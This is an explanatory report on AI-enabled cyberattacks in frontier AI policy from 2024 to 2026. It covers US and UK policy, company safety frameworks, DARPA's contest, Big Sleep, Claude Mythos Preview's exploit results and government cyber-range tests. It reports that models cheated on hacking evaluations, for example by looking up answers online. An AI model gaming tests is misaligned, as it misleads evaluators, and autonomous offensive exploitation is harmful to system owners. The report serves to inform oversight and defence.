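# AI-enabled cyberattacks as a concern of frontier AI policy, 2024 to 2026

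## What frontier AI policy worried about before 2025

AI-enabled cyberattacks are attempts to break into, control or damage computer systems using an AI model to do some of the work. Governments began writing policy about them in 2023, as one item in a new field concerned with frontier AI. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), written in preparation for the first international summit on the subject, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. A model at the frontier in 2023 was far behind it by 2026, so a rule about frontier AI covers different models each year.

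The same officials divided the dangers into misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and loss of control, where the system acts against its makers' intentions. They gave biological attacks and cyberattacks as examples of misuse. Officials usually classify biological attacks under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

By 2026 several governments were giving hacking as much attention as biological weapons, and some policies gave it more. The size of that change depends on how much attention each had received before 2025, and hacking was already getting some.

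### A flaw, an attack and a fix

An invented example can explain the main terms used in arguments about AI and hacking. Suppose a company sells a program that hospitals use to receive forms from patients. A programmer forgot to make it check what kind of file a patient sends, so a stranger can send a small program instead of a form, and the hospital's server will run it. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. To use it, a hacker still has to write a working script that delivers the disguised program and gives her control of the server. That script is an exploit. As long as the software company doesn't know about the flaw, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it, and hospitals have no fix to install. The hacker copies the patient records of two hospitals and demands a ransom.

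An investigator at the second hospital works out how the hacker got in and tells the company, which releases a patch, a corrected piece of code, nine days later. The flaw is now called an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became public. Hospitals that install the patch the same night can no longer be attacked through this flaw. A clinic that waits for its spring maintenance is still exposed, and in one way it is worse off than before, because other hackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap.

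An AI model could find the flaw, write the exploit or carry out the theft for an attacker. It could also find the flaw for the company and draft the patch. A model may have one of these skills without the others.

### The American list

In July 2023, the White House published an early list of concerns in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary commitments by several AI companies. The companies agreed to "red-team" any model more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having testers attack it to draw out harmful behaviour. They promised significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, particularly whether a model makes it easier to make or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The next item was cyber capabilities, meaning help with finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, or running an operation. The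 document noted that these capabilities could also serve defenders and so "might be appropriate to include in a system", a qualification it did not attach to the entry on weapons.

On October 30, 2023 President Joe Biden turned part of this list into duties with Executive Order 14110, which President Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The duties fell on companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". As printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the definition took in models with broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). Such a model also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden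 gave three examples of the danger:

- a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons;
- a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of target;
- a model that escapes human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what it does.

A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards. The first two examples are worded differently, which matters for later evidence. The worry about weapons was how much a model would help someone without training, while the worry about hacking was automation and reach, regardless of the user's skill.

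Since nobody could say in advance which models would turn out to be dangerous, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department came up with a better test. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The smallest computing cluster that had to be reported under the order could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, it would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold and about seventeen minutes to reach the biological one. Biden set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code.

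Once a model crossed either threshold, companies had to report on both dangers. Until the government issued testing standards, they had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on non-state actors acquiring or using biological weapons, or on finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

The order's section on CBRN threats had "a particular focus on biological weapons". It told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons and to send the president recommendations on regulating the models concerned. It told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The most practical measures dealt with companies that make DNA to order. White House science officials were to write a framework for screening orders and customers, and agencies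 that fund life-science research were to make grantees buy only from suppliers that followed it. Such a rule is appealing because it works whatever the AI can do, since people who have designed a dangerous sequence on a computer still have to order the DNA or make it themselves.

The order did address hacking. It called for rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity, and would have their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The Treasury had to publish advice for banks on AI-related cybersecurity risks. The Pentagon and Homeland Security each had 180 days to complete a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems. But the cloud rules extended a national emergency over foreign hacking that dated from 2015, and the pilots used AI for defense. A smaller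 provision, on releasing federal data, gave hacking less weight than CBRN weapons. Biden asked for guidelines covering data that could aid either CBRN weapons or autonomous offensive hacking, but in the Federal Register text, the requirement that agencies review their data and act on the worst risks mentions only CBRN.

Outside analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw the same priorities. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, they discussed the misuse debate after the British summit and wrote that biosecurity "stands out" as a common focus of international governance, then discussed Biden's order.

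### Britain and the Bletchley summit

British ministers and analysts ordered the dangers of AI slightly differently. In a speech on October 26, 2023, reported by Computer Weekly, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak listed chemical and biological weapons first, then terrorism, then cyberattacks together with disinformation and fraud. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, issued that month and based partly on intelligence, rated digital risks both the most likely and the highest in impact up to 2025.

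The top-ranked category included fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as well as hacking, so its rank does not show that cyberattacks were already the main concern. The analysts were also looking only about eighteen months ahead. They expected AI to make phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access) faster and more convincing. They considered experiments in using AI to find vulnerabilities much less mature, and thought it "unlikely" (a 25 to 35 percent chance on their probability scale) that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. They accepted that AI could gather the knowledge needed to make weapons, but pointed to other obstacles, including the need for components, equipment and practical skill.

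The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, in that order, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A roundtable on misuse described a smaller risk from existing models. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), it concluded that models of GPT-4's class made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and its published summary did not rank either threat above the other.

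The Bletchley summit imposed no legal duties, but it did lead to plans for governments to test AI models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute for this purpose, and the participating governments and companies agreed that states should have a role in testing the next generation of models before release, as the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but the testing plan did not depend on settling that, and a body that tests for several dangers can shift its effort as results come in.

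### The first company frameworks

Companies were meanwhile writing rules for themselves. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. The policy set "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic counted both CBRN and cyber threats as possible causes of catastrophe, which it defined as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But its "first area of effort" was bioweapons, with work on cyber to follow. The policy did include some hacking tests. In one, a model had to break into a mock website and steal free access to an AI service. That test was meant to show whether a model could acquire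 resources and survive without human help, so it is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to a criminal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, listed cybersecurity first among four tracked categories, ahead of CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy, and applied the same rule to all four. OpenAI would release only models that rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any that still rated "critical". For cyber, "high" meant, among other things, producing valuable exploits against well-defended targets with no human help, and "critical" meant finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in all software. OpenAI deliberately left vulnerability discovery out of its lowest level, reasoning that the harm comes from building and using an exploit, so a model that could only spot flaws might still rate as "low". The company called its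 thresholds speculative.

Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024, with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). The *Frontier Safety Framework* itself set warning levels in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. By the middle of 2024, all three developers had plans that covered hacking, and only Anthropic had said explicitly that biology would come first.

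### How to tell that a risk has risen

Mentioning a risk takes little effort, and a count of mentions would show hacking and biology level in 2023. Four signs together give a better measure. The first is that official texts name the risk, as they did with hacking from the beginning. The second is that the risk triggers duties or restrictions. Biology was ahead here in the United States, with its own reporting threshold and DNA-screening rules. The third is that a government gives the risk staff and money. The two risks were closer on this count, since Biden's order called for a biosecurity study and cyber-defence pilots, and Britain's new institute was to look at many dangers at once. The fourth is that officials explicitly rank the risk first for a stated period. The order of a list proves very little. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, put cybersecurity first in 2023 and listed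 it after biological and chemical capabilities in a later version. Duties and budgets deserve the most weight because they require effort or money.

None of the signs can establish that the danger itself grew. Several kinds of evidence bear on that question, and each proves something different. When an AI system finds a flaw in real software, that proves the ability exists under conditions the developer chose. Government tests can track the trend across many models on the same tasks, though often on simulated networks that nobody is defending. Companies' reports on hackers who use their models prove that attackers have taken up AI, but they seldom show how much the attackers would have managed without it, and they omit anyone the company failed to catch. An incident proves that a break-in happened, but not how often to expect another. Official documents and laws prove what governments did,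 but not whether they were right. Experts can weigh all of this together, but their conclusions are still beliefs. Different kinds of evidence can also point in different directions. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Washington roundtable in July 2025 where some fifty experts heard that AI models matched or beat human specialists on many narrow technical tasks. The experts still broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been incremental, because phishing, stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities remained profitable enough.

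## AI systems that find software flaws, and how officials responded

Between 2024 and 2026, a US government agency, Google and Anthropic each showed publicly that AI systems could find flaws in widely used software. The results grew from a single bug in a database program to thousands of suspected flaws in operating systems, browsers and encryption code. The agency's contest is the easiest of these demonstrations to check because its organisers had planted most of the flaws and knew how many there were.

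### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025 with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. The 42 teams that entered had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) without human help once the contest began. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024, the teams' systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one real bug in the database program SQLite.

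Seven teams reached the final. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it worked from the teams' code, the contest's logs and talks with the organisers. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team. Each system ran unattended for about 143 hours on a budget of $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for language models. The organisers sent it either whole programs to search or only recent changes to them. A system could earn up to two points for an input that made the program misbehave, which proved that the flaw was real, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. It could also score by judging whether another tool's warning was genuine and by grouping its findings correctly. Slow answers earned as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part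 of its score.

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones. A language model's training data might have covered the old flaws, but not the new ones.

The competing AI systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The systems also found 18 real flaws, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

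DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared this with the bounties that companies pay for reported bugs, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. This comparison overstates the AI systems' cost advantage because several tasks could concern the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted a proof, a patch, a judged warning or a group of findings as one successful task. Its total spending figure of $359,000 implies roughly 2,400 successful tasks, far more than the number of flaws, so many tasks must have concerned the same ones. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each, but this overstates the cost per flaw because seven teams were paying to look for the same ones.

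The teams' ranking is a poor guide to whose AI was best. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to which systems kept running. One system stopped permanently after its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. The finalists also combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. The final therefore measured whole systems, and is weaker evidence of what a language model could do alone.

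Officials had funded the contest, including $29.5 million in prizes, and welcomed the results. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible, said it had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible" in finding and fixing vulnerabilities automatically, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, the agencies had awarded $830,000 of it for 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA staff briefed the councils through which industries such as health care coordinate their security, and the Department of Health and Human Services began a medical device project with Trail of Bits, the second-placed team. Other operators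 were slower to adopt the tools, and Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical-infrastructure organisations.

These officials saw these systems as tools that defenders should adopt quickly. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use, which suggests it did not think of the systems mainly as weapons.

### Big Sleep

The SQLite bug from the 2024 semifinal prompted Google researchers to test whether their AI agent, Big Sleep, could find a more serious flaw in the same program. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had built the agent together. The researchers showed it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the programmers had missed. Human researchers often work this way because similar bugs tend to be near one that has just been fixed.

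Big Sleep, an AI agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory error in SQLite that an attacker could probably have exploited. Google Project Zero (2024) reported it to SQLite's developers in early October, and they fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The team later tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. They still called the results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well.

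The next summer, Kent Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found an SQLite vulnerability that only attackers knew about, before anyone could exploit it. Big Sleep had used information from Google's threat-intelligence staff that pointed to the flaw. Walker believed that no AI agent had directly foiled an attack of this kind before.

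The flaw existed, and SQLite's developers had patched it in late June. The rest of Google's account is hard to judge because the company refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for its article *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders do not know how much Google's staff had told the agent or how they knew that attackers were aware of the flaw. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and it listed no SQLite flaws at the time. This neither confirms nor refutes Google's account, because the catalogue is incomplete and Google said the attack never took place.

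### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release publicly because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) described a month of testing.

The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and finished with either a report or a statement that it had found nothing. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers had it rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Each copy then searched a different file, starting with the highest rated. A final copy read the reports and filtered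 out flaws that were real but trivial.

The most quoted result concerns the browser Firefox. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' code, which the browser's maker, Mozilla, has since fixed. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview to turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more. This shows a very large jump in skill between the two models. However, the 181 figure counts successful attempts rather than separate flaws, and the target was a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences, so the exploits would not necessarily work on an ordinary user's computer.

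In another test, the researchers used fully patched software. They ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on five levels, the highest being complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on ten separate targets.

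In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any machine that answered over the network. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers pointed out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the cost of the whole search is the fair figure. The model could not exploit some of the flaws it found, including a serious error in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

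Two other results bear more directly on misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* described a test with 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled person would once have needed days or weeks, so attackers could make much better use of the patch gap. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model one evening for a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Biden's 2023 order had raised concerns about untrained people only in connection with weapons, but by this account those concerns applied to hacking too.

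### Why new flaws make a better test

Most tests of hacking ability use published vulnerabilities, so a model can pass by repeating a write-up from its training data. Carlini and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, and in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs.

If a model finds a zero-day flaw that nobody has written about, the flaw cannot have been in its training text, so the model must have found it by examining the program. This reasoning holds only if the flaw really was unpublished, which someone has to check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 of Anthropic's findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though the model may have found some of these before the patches appeared. Finding new flaws also doesn't show that the flaws matter,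 since a model could find many that no attacker would bother to use.

Anthropic returned to published flaws in May with *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reported on three benchmarks of exploit writing.

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 fixed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome | Could run any code it liked on 21 | 2 for the only other model to manage it, using a proprietary set-up |
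| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 fixed flaws in many kinds of software, two hours each | 157 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from contracts that run as code on a blockchain, using 12 exploits reported in 2026 | About $35 million | About $20 million for the next-best model |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are open to the objection about memory. SCONE-bench is less so, because its exploits came to light after the models' training data ended. One of the model's methods on ExploitBench also counts against a simple memory explanation. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, recognised it as an idea that he and another expert had discussed in private and dropped as too complicated, and he knew of no public information about it. ExploitGym's main trials ran with some security defences switched off, which limits how well they measure real attacks.

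The British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, ran its own tests and found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anthropic noted this result in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme to give selected defenders access to the model. The company also planned to work with the US and allied governments to bring more organisations into the programme.

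### Weaknesses in encryption

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption methods. Software flaws are usually programming mistakes that a few changed lines of code can fix, but everyone who relies on a weak encryption method may have to replace it.

HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Its designers, including researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break much of the encryption now in use. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using the AI model Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. The designers checked the attack and agreed. It roughly halved the block size, which governs how much work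 it takes to recover a secret key. That work grows exponentially with the block size, so the loss of security was severe. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers withdrew HAWK from the government's selection process on July 29.

The process worked as it should, exposing the weakness in HAWK before any system in everyday use depended on it. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but it applied only to a deliberately weakened version. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes the two results as "very different in quality" but adds that specialists in either area might disagree.

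The November results were more relevant to encryption in actual use. Lattice cryptography protects secrets with problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the main US standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on grids with extra mathematical structure. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum method for attacking some problems on structured grids. Two weeks earlier, it had shown the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers.

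CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. At the key sizes in use, it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impossible in practice. Cryptographers had believed that longer keys would make a quantum attack harder very quickly, but Anthropic's method showed that for these problems the difficulty rises much more slowly. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon and could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers, and some of its other findings strengthened the case for grids without the extra structure. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026),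 that the results did not break lattice cryptography.

CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards because the older methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also urged the US standards agency to approve methods built on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not undermine them all. The National Security Agency, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI also called for a fast move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*.

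### Can anyone check what the developers report?

Apart from DARPA's contest, all of these demonstrations came from companies with an AI model to promote. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data and complained that Anthropic was announcing large numbers of vulnerabilities, almost none of them patched, while refusing to release the details.

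Anthropic kept the details secret because more than 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of their unreleased reports so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered the reports. They acknowledged that a fingerprint proves only that a file existed, and that the file could be empty.

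Anthropic also had evidence from human reviewers. In April, contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. By late May reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent to be real and 62.4 percent to be high or critical. But Anthropic had hired the firms, and developers who received reports gave lower ratings. In September, Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the developers had scored. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the developers 51.3 percent. The samples differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but Anthropic's early claims of thousands of severe vulnerabilities now look inflated.

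Critics sometimes overreach when they question whether the flaws are real. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and called this a staggering failure. The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) listed 629 patched flaws on its dashboard, up from 421 in September, while the ledger's total had risen by only 15. VulnCheck itself counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public vulnerability catalogue, about twice its figure for fixes. These entries name specific flaws in software including OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel, and any competent programmer can look them up.

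VulnCheck has a stronger case about the reported accuracy of 94.2 percent, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody else had already reported it or the developers don't intend to fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found much lower accuracy in the reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent him. Of the 25 he had assessed, he decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which could mean that most were of little use to them or that developers fixed them in time.

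The best evidence for the developers' claims comes from people with no reason to flatter them. HAWK's designers confirmed an attack that ended their own project. ExploitBench checked Anthropic's results and transcripts directly. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that the models find real and sometimes serious flaws. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 by November, so it is still unknown how many are worth an attacker's time.

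Finding flaws had meanwhile become much faster than fixing them. Some volunteer developers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches quickly enough. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified the company's human capacity to check findings as the bottleneck. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to developers, who had patched about one in eight.

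## Government tests of AI hacking ability

Government testers give models from rival developers the same hacking tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs similar tests.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness. For example, a website's login page might mishandle unusual input, and the model would have to find the mistake, exploit it and read the file containing the flag. Scoring is simple because the tester only has to check whether the model returned the right text. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The 70 tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*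 include 18 that would require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and 8 that would require an expert with at least ten years' experience.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 percent to Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent, The Decoder reported. That gap was within the margin of error and smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's own score since the first test, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better.

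A model can also get the flag without doing any hacking. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved some tasks in Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, by looking up the answers online. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score. Even when a model doesn't cheat, the tests cover one skill at a time, usually with nobody watching for intruders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem 2025) gave this lack of realism as a reason for the institute to build its own simulated networks, or cyber ranges.

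AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all of them. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

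The later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version had failed it after getting stuck in the office computer systems that come before the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack a factory. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, and a government that tested the model only at its announcement would have underestimated the later version.

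AISI acknowledged that these ranges were easy targets. They had no security staff or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could keep trying noisy methods that a real company might have noticed and blocked. The model also started inside the network, although getting in can be a large part of a real attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

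### Time horizons and doubling times

AISI tracks progress over several years using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It then uses a model's results on tasks of different lengths to calculate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 80 percent.

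AISI's tests suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can solve about four in five tasks like those in AISI's collection that would take an expert 16 minutes, when limited to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The model might take more or less time than the expert. It could also solve some tasks that would take an expert longer, but less reliably.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The yearly growth follows from the number of doublings that fit into twelve months:

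- At 8 months, a year holds 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 doublings. Two to the power of 1.5 is about 2.8, so a 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes.
- At 4.7 months, a year holds 12 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 2.55 doublings. Two to the power of 2.55 is about 5.9, so the same horizon would reach about 94 minutes.

Over two years, the first rate gives an eightfold increase and the second about 34-fold. A revision of a few months therefore makes a large difference to anyone planning a multi-year defence programme.

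AISI warned that its curve was fitted to past models and was not a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because it had too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Few of the six task lengths came from timing people, so the time horizons of the newest models are very uncertain. The earlier trend is more certain. When any single model was left out, the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering in general.

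Because of the token limit, all these time horizons understate what an attacker with a large budget could do, though they are useful for comparing models under equal conditions. AISI allows forty times as many tokens on its ranges, 100 million, and found that models were still improving when they reached that limit. It kept the lower limit for time horizons because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

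### A network with better defences

AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the complaint about easy targets with a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer".

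Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing secret commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords. They had to obtain a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research area, which would give them control of its Windows machines. AISI told them only the goal.

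| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), which also reports that AISI spent five months building the range.

The Last Ones had a deliberately planted route through it for models to find. Zero Energy had none, so the two models had to discover weaknesses that AISI, the NCSC and the American security company SpecterOps had not put there on purpose. The models did so by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

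The network was still easier to attack than a well-run real one. Its security software ran automatically, and nobody responded to alarms. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as internal ones, so they could skip the outer machines that AISI had meant them to break into first. The range also had no cloud services or real users. The result is good evidence that the models can find a way through a carefully built network, but almost none that they could do so unnoticed.

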